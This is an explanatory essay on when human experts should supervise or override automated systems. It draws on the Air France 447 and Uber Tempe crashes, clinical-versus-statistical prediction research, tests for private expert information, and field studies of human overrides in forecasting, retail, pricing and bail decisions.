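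| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. On Flight 1549, the flight computers prevented a stall even with the stick pulled fully back. On Flight 447, the computers rejected the inconsistent speed readings and switched to a mode without that protection. The copilot who was flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning.

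The crew had recognised that the speed readings were wrong, but they never connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The computers had also detected the inconsistency but displayed no message about it. Instead, the screen listed its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and the second copilot read these out in no clear order. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. BEA thought the crew may never have identified the stall warning among the other sounds.

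The flight director, a pair of bars that shows which way to steer, may also have misled the flying pilot. It disappeared several times, returned in a different mode, and at times pointed upwards. BEA thought he might have followed it. He may also have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. Pilots had learned to associate shaking with excessive speed as well as with a stall, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

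The stall warning then became confusing. The system treated its angle readings as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

Fading attention explains little of this. The BEA found no signs of drowsiness in the cockpit recording, and the pilots responded to the disconnection at once. They struggled to understand what had happened while also flying by hand at an altitude where they had never practised doing so.

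### Does the crash count against Cummings's model?

Cummings blames the crash on the pilots' lack of knowledge or expertise, and their training records support her. Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Their stall exercises were at about 10,000 feet, and they knew the stall warning was coming.

Still, this defence would be circular if the crash were the only evidence that the pilots were not experts. Cummings's definition avoids this problem because it makes expertise depend on varied experience, which can be judged separately from the crash. By that standard, the copilots were poorly prepared for this failure.

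The captain did not identify the stall either, although he had nearly 11,000 flight hours and had qualified on more than 20 types of aircraft. But when he entered the cockpit, the stall was already under way, his two colleagues were confused and the alarms were intermittent. Bainbridge's argument explains his position well, since he had not been in control and so had not built up a picture of events. We can infer little from his failure about what he would have done if he had been in his seat from the start.

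Cummings's diagram gives people a larger role as uncertainty rises. The handover on Flight 447 was consistent with this, because the automation gave up control when its information became unreliable. But it left two surprised people to fly the aircraft at a very bad time, so the crash counts against using the diagram to justify handing over control whenever uncertainty rises. Cummings's own design questions would have raised this problem, because they include whether people can compensate for poor sensors without becoming overloaded.

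The situation did not demand much expert judgement at first. The pilots already had a procedure, which was to hold a set nose angle and thrust while they looked up more exact values. In BEA's simulation of the first minute with no pilot inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its nose angle and altitude changed little. In Cummings's terms, the immediate response required skills and rules, which she would normally assign to a machine.

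Other crews did better in the 13 similar losses of airspeed readings that BEA studied on Airbus A330s and A340s. The aircraft stayed within safe limits every time. None of the crews appears to have applied the official procedure, and four did not recognise that their airspeed readings were unreliable. They kept the aircraft steady or descended while the probes cleared. These cases are decent evidence that pilots can be useful backups, although 13 events, all with usable records and surviving crews, cannot establish how often pilots fail. They also suggest that restraint in the first minute helped more than a correct diagnosis.

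BEA thought other crews were likely to repeat the Flight 447 crew's failure to respond to the first brief stall warnings. Pilots in the other events had also tended to distrust the warning, so BEA did not treat the accident as simply the failure of an unusually weak crew. An airline that relies on pilots' expertise in an emergency has to check that its ordinary pilots have that expertise.

### A monitor who was not watching

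On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety operator behind the wheel was looking at a mobile phone until about a second before the collision.

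Police concluded that an attentive operator could have prevented the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had recently gone from two operators per car to one. It had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to turn off when Uber's software was driving.

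The operator chose to look at a phone, so laboratory findings about fading attention do not fully excuse the operator. But those findings do mean that a company that asks people to watch an uneventful road for hours should expect some of them to look for something else to do. The operator was also supposed to be the safeguard against software that the company knew was unfinished.

Crash reports give a limited view of how safety drivers perform in general. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and June 2025. All involved vehicles whose automated driving system had been on within the 30 seconds before the crash. One common type was a sideswipe between vehicles travelling in the same direction. Cars with no safety driver struck the other vehicle in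 8 of 242 such crashes and were struck in the rest. Cars whose safety driver had just deliberately taken over struck the other vehicle in 8 of 24.

Taking over might have caused some of those collisions, for example through a hurried swerve. But safety drivers intervene when a situation already looks dangerous, so the takeovers would include more difficult cases however well the drivers responded. The reports also leave out every crash that a safety driver prevented. Espeland describes the figures without drawing conclusions about safety from them.

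### Keeping people active

The most obvious remedy is to give the operator more of the work. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators take manual control for a short period each shift to maintain their skill and their feel for the process. She warned against deliberately causing more computer failures to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the system.

The experiments she reviewed gave mixed results. People controlled a single simple task better by hand, but in a complex cockpit simulator overall control was better with an autopilot. In another study, computer advice made performance worse because the operators still made every decision and also had to check the computer. Activity therefore helps only if it keeps people in touch with the process and leaves them enough attention for other work. However, even full manual control did not keep people's brain activity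 up during Cummings's four-hour drives.

### Practising failures

Simulators let people practise emergencies too dangerous to create on purpose, but their value depends on what they simulate. All three pilots of Flight 447 had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. But they knew what was coming, and the exercise produced none of the messages that filled the screen on the actual flight. BEA recommended adding surprise to training and having pilots regularly practise recovering from stalls by hand at high altitude.

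Operators can't rehearse failures that no one has imagined, so Bainbridge proposed teaching them general strategies and giving trainees rare faults that the instructor knew about but they did not. She found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions didn't cover a situation. For Flight 447, a general habit of holding the aircraft steady before diagnosing the fault might have been enough, and it would also have worked for failures other than ice.

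### Monitoring attention

Cummings thinks that cars which expect drivers to intervene will need to check whether the driver is ready before relying on them. The Humans and Autonomy Lab's *Boredom and Driverless Cars* describes her group's research into whether near-infrared light, which can track blood oxygen in the brain, can reliably detect boredom and workload.

Hakiminejad, Azimi and Gomero (2026) combined this method with eye tracking and other bodily measurements in a driving simulator. In their preliminary results, how quickly drivers took control varied with the type of task, and the measurements differed from person to person. They argue for monitoring tailored to each driver. They showed that such a system is feasible, but have not yet shown that it prevents crashes.

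Simple monitoring could catch obvious lapses. A camera that sounded an alarm whenever the operator looked down for several seconds would probably have interrupted the lapse in Tempe. It would have done little for the crew of Flight 447, who were alert and looking at their instruments. A driver can also face the road and notice nothing, much as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without taking in the numbers. Even when a monitor detects that a driver isn't ready, the car still has to respond.

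### Machines that make themselves safe

If people cannot respond in time, the machine must be able to respond safely by itself. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown when stopping is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost. She argued that engineers should not build the system if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

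A robotaxi that pulls over and waits for advice follows this approach and gives its remote assistant the time that Bainbridge's operator lacks. The San Francisco power cut showed that stopping is safe only if the car doesn't block something more important. A car on a fast road also has to reach a suitable place to stop, using sensors that may have contributed to the failure.

An aircraft cannot stop in flight, but flying steadily can give its pilots time. On Flight 447, a system that kept the wings level and the nose and thrust at safe settings might have given the pilots a minute to work out what was wrong. The system would have needed reliable information about the aircraft's attitude, but not accurate airspeed.

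Such a system would also need to show the crew clearly what it was doing. Bainbridge pointed out that automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, and wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". BEA asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle at which the wings meet the air, so pilots could recognise a stall directly. With a steady aircraft and a clear display, the crew would have had a better chance to use whatever expertise they had.

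## How can an expert know something that a prediction misses?

Since the 1950s, researchers have found that simple statistical rules usually predict as well as trained professionals, or better. This finding challenges one reason for keeping an expert in a system, which is that the expert may know something the machine does not.

### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple formulas. The predicted outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every case, according to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein.

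Grove, Zald and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis that pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Each study compared a person's informal judgement with the result of a fixed procedure, such as an equation. The procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. According to Kahneman and Klein, the procedure did better in 63 studies, the person did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

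The 65 draws between experts and formulas can support either side. An expert who only matches a formula is hard to justify on accuracy, since the formula is usually cheaper, but replacing that expert would not have improved the predictions. The meta-analysis left out non-human outcomes such as the weather, so it is weaker evidence about aircraft or reactors than about patients.

Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from 11 personality test scores. He then built a formula for each clinician, using the weight that clinician gave to each score. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Each formula used only the clinician's own weights, so the clinicians must have been losing accuracy by applying their methods inconsistently.

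### The broken leg

Meehl recognised one clear exception. Suppose a formula predicts very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week. Someone who knows the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

The broken leg is private information, meaning something relevant that the person knows but that is missing from the algorithm's data. It is also decisive and rare. If broken legs were common among cinemagoers, the designer would have included them in the formula.

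The exception is easy to abuse because almost any case has something unusual about it. If a formula is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no predictions, an expert who reverses ten of them at random will most likely correct two and spoil eight. To break even, the expert has to pick cases in which the formula is wrong half the time, although it is wrong only a fifth of the time overall. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but a feeling that the man looks tired probably doesn't.

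*The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) makes a more general argument against relying on individual circumstances. In its model, a human evaluator learns a few facts chosen to suit each person, while an algorithm uses a longer list that is the same for everyone. Even if the human always learns the facts that help the person most, the expected benefit of tailoring shrinks towards zero as the number of possible facts grows. When the outcome depends on a complicated combination of many facts, a handful of them usually reveals little, however well chosen.

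Under mild conditions, if there are at least 14 facts in total, someone who wants an accurate evaluation should prefer an algorithm that has 90% of them to a human who has 10%.

But this result depends on the person not knowing in advance which of the unusual facts matter. It can fail when only a few facts are relevant, or when someone already knows what a particular fact implies. For example, everybody knows that a person with a broken leg is unlikely to go to the cinema. Iakovlev and Liang therefore give a good reason to doubt that a sympathetic conversation beats a long questionnaire, but their argument does not rule out Meehl's exception. They also exclude information that an algorithm cannot obtain.

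### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts often cannot name the fact that a prediction misses. They have a strong impression that something is wrong and have to decide whether to act on it. Kahneman and Klein, who started with opposing views of expert intuition, tried to establish when such impressions deserve trust.

Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he understood each one, but his assessments were almost useless for predicting how they did at the training school. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. The two expected to disagree about intuition but mostly agreed.

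They require that the environment contain cues reliably connected with what happens next, and that the person have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but develops only under identifiable conditions.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection in a baby before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they used. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. No algorithm could have used them then because nobody had recorded them. The information stopped being private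 once the researchers wrote it down, because they could then teach it to new nurses and a programmer could have added it to an algorithm.

Share prices fail the first condition. If public information reliably predicted a rise, traders would already have bought the share and pushed up its price. Long-term political forecasts fail it too. Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for many years and found them no more accurate than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

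Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century doctor was admired for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue and did not wash his hands, so he was infecting the people whose illness he predicted, and every new case seemed to confirm his skill.

Experience can make people confident without making them skilled. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people cannot reliably tell by introspection which of their intuitions come from skill. Professionals who are good at one task may feel just as sure about a related task at which they have no skill. For example, an auditor may judge unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud badly.

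### The conflict with Cummings's model

Cummings assigns people more of the work as uncertainty rises. Kahneman and Klein interpret the evidence in almost the opposite way. They argue that people do much worse than algorithms when cues are weak, because a formula can detect faint regularities and apply them consistently. They also expect algorithms to do better in highly predictable settings, where people's attention lapses, and this agrees with the lower part of Cummings's diagram.

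The conflict is at the top of the diagram. A very unpredictable situation could fail both conditions for trusting an expert, because it may contain no reliable cues and nobody can have practised for a situation that has never occurred.

Cummings's side can reply that a rare situation can still have usable cues. Kahneman and Klein themselves accept that an environment can have reliable cues and still be very uncertain, giving poker and warfare as examples. A good poker player loses many hands but can still recognise a favourable bet.

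| Situation | Are there usable cues? | Has the expert practised? |
|---|---|---|
| A newborn developing an infection | Yes | Yes, on many babies |
| An airliner losing both engines | Yes, including height, speed and distance | Rarely the whole emergency, but often its parts |
| A skyscraper fire after unexpected damage to the heat shielding | Probably | No |
| Choosing shares | Hardly any | Yes, but practice does not help |

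Captain Sullenberger had never lost both engines at low altitude before, but the aircraft still obeyed the laws of flight, so he could use skills he already had. Pilots judge height, speed and distance on every approach and get immediate feedback. The crew of Air France Flight 447 also had usable cues, including a stall warning, but had not practised manual flying at high altitude.

This reply supports a narrower version of Cummings's claim, that people should be given the work when information is missing but the situation still follows patterns they have learned. If nothing available predicts the outcome, an expert may add confidence without improving accuracy. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to assign a task to a person, and a designer also has to find out what the person has learned to recognise.

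Her definition of expertise also needs to include feedback. It requires experience in widely varying circumstances, which covers only part of the second condition. Someone could make decisions in varied circumstances for twenty years without finding out which decisions were wrong.

Kahneman and Klein do give experts one role that fits her model well. They regard the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. A doctor may realise that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness and deliberately search for the cause. To do this, the doctor needs to know what normal cases look like, but doesn't need to have seen the same abnormal case before.

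### Why accuracy is not enough

Since experts' confidence is a poor guide, a designer needs evidence from past decisions. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) explains why comparing the expert's accuracy with the algorithm's can mislead.

A simple example shows the problem. Let the outcome be

Y = X + U,

where X is in the algorithm's data and U is private information. X and U are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The algorithm predicts X, so it misses by U. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, is 1.

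The expert knows only U and always guesses 2 too high, reporting E = U + 2. The expert's miss is

Y − E = (X + U) − (U + 2) = X − 2,

which gives a mean squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. By this measure the expert is five times worse than the algorithm. But past records would reveal the constant excess of 2. Anyone who subtracted it and added the algorithm's prediction would get

X + (E − 2) = X + U = Y,

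a perfect prediction every time.

A second expert knows only X and reports X + 2. This expert misses by U − 2, so the error is also 5. The report adds nothing because the algorithm already has X. The first expert is just as inaccurate but supplies everything the algorithm lacks.

Simply averaging the algorithm's prediction with the first expert's gives an error of 1.5, which is worse than using the algorithm alone. The expert's information helps only after someone has corrected the bias.

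### The independence test

In practice nobody records U, so a designer cannot check directly whether an expert is using it. Alur and colleagues test for it indirectly. If the expert adds nothing to the recorded features X, then the outcome Y is independent of the expert's prediction E given X, meaning that E does not help predict Y among cases with the same recorded features.

The test works as follows:

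1. Gather past cases with their recorded features, the expert's predictions and the outcomes.
2. Pair up cases whose features are identical, or as similar as possible.
3. Calculate the expert's loss, a measure of total error such as the number of wrong predictions.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are.
5. Calculate the loss again, and repeat the shuffling many times, say 1,000.
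6. Find the share of shuffled versions with a lower loss than the original, breaking ties at random. This share, plus a small correction for the limited number of shuffles, is the p-value.

Suppose two cases have the same recorded features. If the expert uses only those features, chance alone determines which case gets which prediction, so swapping the predictions should not systematically make them less accurate. Swapping usually does make them less accurate if the expert can tell the cases apart by something unrecorded. A small p-value means that an expert using only the recorded features would rarely predict this well by luck.

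Two cases from the example have X = 1. In one, U is −0.5, so the outcome is 0.5 and the first expert predicts 1.5. In the other, U is 1, so the outcome is 2 and the first expert predicts 3. Both predictions are 1 too high, so the total squared error is 2. Swapping the two predictions raises it to 6.5. The second expert predicts 3 in both cases, so a swap leaves the error unchanged. The test therefore distinguishes between two equally accurate experts.

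### Doctors and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. A doctor had to decide whether to admit each patient. To help with this decision, doctors can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which measures risk from nine characteristics such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return to hospital within that time.

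| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | High-risk patients admitted | Low-risk patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' judgement | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

(High-risk patients here are those who turned out to have one of the bad outcomes.)

The score was more accurate overall, but the doctors were deliberately cautious because wrongly sending a patient home can be far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital.

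The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine characteristics. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair could change the number of errors only if the doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of the 44 such pairs, the doctors had admitted the one with the bad outcome (p < 0.001).

The test can easily be checked by hand in a smaller version with 100 pairs, where only six pairs could change the result and the doctors were right in five. Random swapping gets all six right with probability 1/64 and exactly five right with probability 6/64. Counting half of the ties, where swapping also gets five right, gives 1/64 + 3/64 = 0.0625, close to the 0.061 that Alur and colleagues got from 1,000 random shuffles. Five out of six suggests that the doctors did better than chance, but 42 out of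 44 is stronger evidence because it would be very unlikely by luck alone.

The doctors may have known, for example, which patients took blood thinners. These drugs can make bleeding worse, and the score does not include them. The result means that no algorithm using only the same nine inputs could fully replace the doctors' information, though one with the full medical record, a list of medicines or a transcript of the conversation might. The score also reduces haemoglobin to a few broad bands, so doctors might have gained information just by looking at the exact figure. Alur and colleagues found similar results when they defined the inputs differently, which makes that explanation less likely.

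The p-value measures how strong the evidence is, not how much the doctors' knowledge helps. That knowledge could affect the error count in only 44 of the 1,000 pairs, partly because the doctors admitted most patients anyway.

Admission can also influence the recorded outcome. Only patients who are in hospital can receive urgent treatment there, so admitting a patient could partly make the doctor's decision look correct. Alur and colleagues reply that a separate specialist usually decides on the treatment, and that the records include discharged patients who had to come back. These safeguards reduce the problem but don't remove it.

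### Cases that algorithms cannot tell apart

Matching pairs become rarer as data get more detailed. The nine characteristics split 2,893 of the bleeding patients into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. X-rays are so detailed that two patients will almost never have identical ones.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore looked for cases that are effectively identical for the purpose of prediction. The designer first chooses a class of algorithms that would be practical to use. A group of cases S is indistinguishable if every algorithm f in that class satisfies

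|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small number. Within such a group, none of the algorithms' predictions has more than a weak linear relationship with the outcome. The designer sorts all cases into groups of this kind, checks whether the expert's predictions still follow the outcomes within each group, and uses them only where they do.

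For outcomes and predictions between 0 and 1, the three researchers proved that a simple correction of the expert's predictions can lower the mean squared error in a group by at least

4 × Cov(Y, E)² − 2α

compared with any algorithm in the class. For example, if the covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcomes is 0.1 and α is negligible, the error falls by at least 0.04.

They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. Three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms overall. But in 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight algorithms reported a collapse. The following counts are calculated from the published rates for this group.

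| | Collapses found (of 106) | Patients correctly cleared (of 42) | Total correct (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues measured performance by correlation with the true diagnosis. An algorithm that gives the same answer for everyone scores zero on this measure, so all three radiologists beat all eight algorithms. Their advantage nearly disappears if we count correct answers instead. The first radiologist cleared 18 patients whom the algorithms had wrongly flagged, but missed 17 real collapses. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a collapse than to raise a false alarm.

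The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so their advantage came from reading the same image differently, not from extra information. The comparison somewhat favours them, because the "true" diagnosis was the majority opinion of five other radiologists, who might share their habits. The algorithms are several years old, and newer ones might be able to tell some of these cases apart.

Many systems, including Waymo's cars, request human help when the software's confidence is low. A system that sent X-rays to a radiologist only when its algorithms disagreed would not have sent any of these 148, because the algorithms agreed on all of them. Designers can use past cases to find where people add something even when the software reports no uncertainty.

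### Asking doctors only where they help

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the same bleeding patients. They considered all decision trees that classify a patient through at most three successive questions about the nine characteristics and the risk score. The method produced seven groups, and the doctors' decisions still carried information about the outcomes within some of them.

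Adding the doctors' decisions for all patients reduced the mean squared error only slightly, from 0.1442 to 0.1362 on 724 patients held back for testing, and the difference could be due to chance. The doctors had information that the trees lacked, but not enough to clearly improve predictions across all patients.

The researchers also tested rules that left only some decisions to doctors. One rule did so in only one of the seven groups and automatically admitted or discharged everyone in the others, which automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who did not need hospital care, compared with 77.0% under the doctors, but it also admitted fewer of those who did need it (97.4% compared with 99.7%).

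About 42% of the patients in the full sample had a bad outcome. At that rate, the selective rule would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions per 1,000 patients and send home about 10 more patients who needed care. Clinical guidelines call for admitting at least 99% of patients who need care, so Alur and colleagues warn that this rule may be unsuitable for real use. A more cautious rule automatically admitted only the highest-risk group, 7.6% of patients. It matched the doctors' results exactly, because they had admitted everyone in that group too.

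Under these rules, the designer decides in advance which cases go to a person. Most workplaces leave that choice to the expert, who may have useful information but still override the algorithm in the wrong cases.

All of these methods also need many comparable cases with recorded predictions and outcomes. A hospital has thousands of bleeding patients, but no airline has had a hundred double engine failures to compare. Airlines could partly make up for this by putting many crews through the same simulated failures without warning and varying the cues that the automation does not receive. For emergencies that nobody has thought to simulate, a designer can only ask whether usable cues are likely to exist and whether the crew has had a chance to learn them.

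## When has experienced judgement beaten data-driven prediction?

Companies, courts and universities often give staff an algorithm's recommendation and let them override it. The results are the best evidence on whether experience improves on the algorithm in ordinary work, but they are easy to misread because people choose when to override.

A planner who improves 60 of the 100 forecasts they change might not have improved 60% of the others, since they may have left those alone because they had nothing to add. An override can also hide the outcome needed to evaluate it. When a judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. Researchers can address this second problem by blocking some overrides at random or by comparing decision-makers who receive similar cases.

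### Adjusting sales forecasts

Manufacturers and shops have to estimate how much of each product they will sell. Software usually projects past sales forward, and planners then adjust the forecast, for instance to account for a promotion next month that the software has no information about. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies to see whether the planners' changes made them more accurate.

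The planners adjusted constantly. At a food manufacturer they changed 91% of the forecasts, and a pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month. As Fildes and Goodwin had reported in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), all this work cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points at three of the companies. (The error is the gap between forecast and actual demand, as a percentage of actual demand.)

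At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments seemed to double the error, from 32% to 65%. But the planners there were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and they called that figure a forecast. Comparing their accuracy with an algorithm's is unfair when the two are predicting different things.

Large adjustments tended to improve forecasts, while small ones often made them worse. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners usually make a big change only when they have solid information about a coming event, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Many small changes were responses to random movements in the sales graph, and some seemed intended only to show that the planner was doing the job.

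This is an example of the selection problem. Large adjustments did well because planners had good reasons for making them, so doubling every small adjustment would probably do more damage.

The direction of an adjustment mattered too. More than a third of the upward adjustments at the three companies should have been downward. For example, if the software predicts sales of 600 units, the planner raises this to 650 and the company sells 580, the error grows from 3.4% to 12.1%. Fildes and Goodwin blamed optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculated that if planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts, their adjustments would have improved accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, though they thought few companies could realistically ban upward changes.

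The error measure exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because it caps the error at 100% for forecasts that are too low but has no limit for those that are too high. Low forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, since a shop that orders too little stock records few sales. Neither effect explains why so many upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, so the optimism is probably real.

A later analysis of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies was less encouraging about adjustments in general. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts. Are they beneficial?* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024) found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only around half of the products. Planners used relevant information poorly and seemed to respond to irrelevant factors instead. Downward adjustments again worked better than upward ones.

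### Car parts with no sales history

Forecasts can be checked for error whether or not anyone acts on them, but a decision's effect on profit is harder to measure, because a shop that keeps a product never learns what it would have earned by replacing it. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, measured this effect with a randomised trial at an American retailer of replacement car parts.

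The retailer had built a tool to identify products that were not worth their shelf space. It used local car registrations, weather and each product's history to forecast demand in each shop. The company's buyers could overrule it and keep a product, and did so more than half the time. During the 12-month trial of more than 30,000 products, some shops followed the buyers' overrides and a random selection of others ignored them.

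Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, they raised it by more than 23% for products in their growth stage, meaning those new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

The size of the losses on older products depends on new products' share of profit. If that share were 10%, for example, overrides would need to have cut profit on older products by about 9% to produce the overall result.

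The trial comes close to a direct test of Cummings's division of labour. The buyers, the tool and the retailer were the same in every comparison, but the products differed in how much history they had. As her model predicts, the tool did better on products with plenty of history and the buyers did better on those with little. Random assignment means the shops following the buyers' choices should not have been better or worse to begin with.

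The buyers had another advantage with new parts, however. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually goes to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer gets parts from the original manufacturer, so the manufacturer knows which new parts are selling long before an independent retailer does. In interviews, Kesavan and Kushwaha learned that buyers and suppliers discussed these sales all the time. The buyers may therefore have done well because demand was less uncertain for them than for the tool.

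The trial cannot fully separate supplier gossip from better judgement of unfamiliar products as the source of the buyers' advantage, since nobody randomly stopped buyers from talking to suppliers. If the advantage came from gossip, buyers would do no better than the tool with a new part that no supplier could tell them about, and the retailer could improve the tool by feeding it the suppliers' figures. Neither would be true if buyers are simply better at judging unfamiliar products.

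The trial also covered only one type of decision, whether to keep a product that the tool had flagged, so the result does not show how well buyers would choose products to drop.

### Discounts at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, has an algorithm that sets prices without human approval. Each week it forecasts demand for a product at 15 possible discount levels. It then chooses a discount of up to 70% for each country to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Managers who specialise in one category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override the algorithm's price with a lower one.

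These managers follow fashion trends closely, and a trend can change before the change appears in sales data. But they have to set the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm can vary it by country. Their overrides covered about 7% of prices and 15% of revenue.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company secretly blocked some of the managers' discounts. For each discount, the company's software estimated the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. To limit the commercial risk, the first experiment covered only the half of the discounts for which the manager's price compared worst. The sample contained about 33,000 products in 12 countries.

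Over 15 days, blocking these discounts raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase is so large partly because profit was low to begin with. With the discounts, half of these product listings would have lost money overall.

The second experiment ran for 13 days in eight countries, covered about 650,000 products and included the overrides that the software predicted would do well.

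| Effect of blocking managers' discounts | First experiment: worst half of overrides | Second experiment: all overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Number of sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No clear effect |

(The second column of results covers only products for which managers had proposed a discount and the company had approved it.)

The overall effect on profit was unclear, but it differed between good and bad overrides. When Huelden and colleagues split the overrides by expected quality, blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, although that result could have been due to chance. Zalando could therefore have predicted, at least roughly, which of its managers' overrides to accept.

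If managers succeed because they have information the algorithm lacks, it is unclear how software using the company's data can identify their best decisions. Huelden and colleagues point to the algorithm's safety limits, which restrict how far it can move a price in a week and how deep a discount can be. A manager can exceed those limits. When the software also predicts that the manager's price will do well, the company has two reasons to make a change that it would not trust the algorithm to make alone.

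The experiments did not test this explanation. If it is right, some of the managers' value comes from having permission to act, and loosening the limits might achieve part of the same gain without the managers.

Two weeks is also a short time to judge a fashion discount. Managers often cut prices to clear stock that is selling badly. Blocking the cut may protect this week's profit but leave the company with coats it has to sell even more cheaply in spring.

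### Judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in an American city, who decide whether defendants go home or to jail before trial. The judges have to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, where misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm gives each defendant a risk score and recommends release or detention, and the judge can override either recommendation.

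Two things make the judges hard to assess. A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one without being any worse at predicting it. And the misconduct that detained defendants would have committed never appears in the records. Angelova and colleagues dealt with both in four steps:

1. Find the share of defendants that a judge releases, say 75%.
2. Set the cutoff on the risk score so that the algorithm would release the same share.
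3. Estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone below the cutoff went free.
4. Compare this with the misconduct of the defendants the judge really released.

The third step works because the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so all judges see similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below the cutoff, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 10% of those released, while judges who release 90% see it from 11%. Extending a line through these two points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 12%. The estimate depends on how the line continues beyond the data, but Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several ways of extending it.

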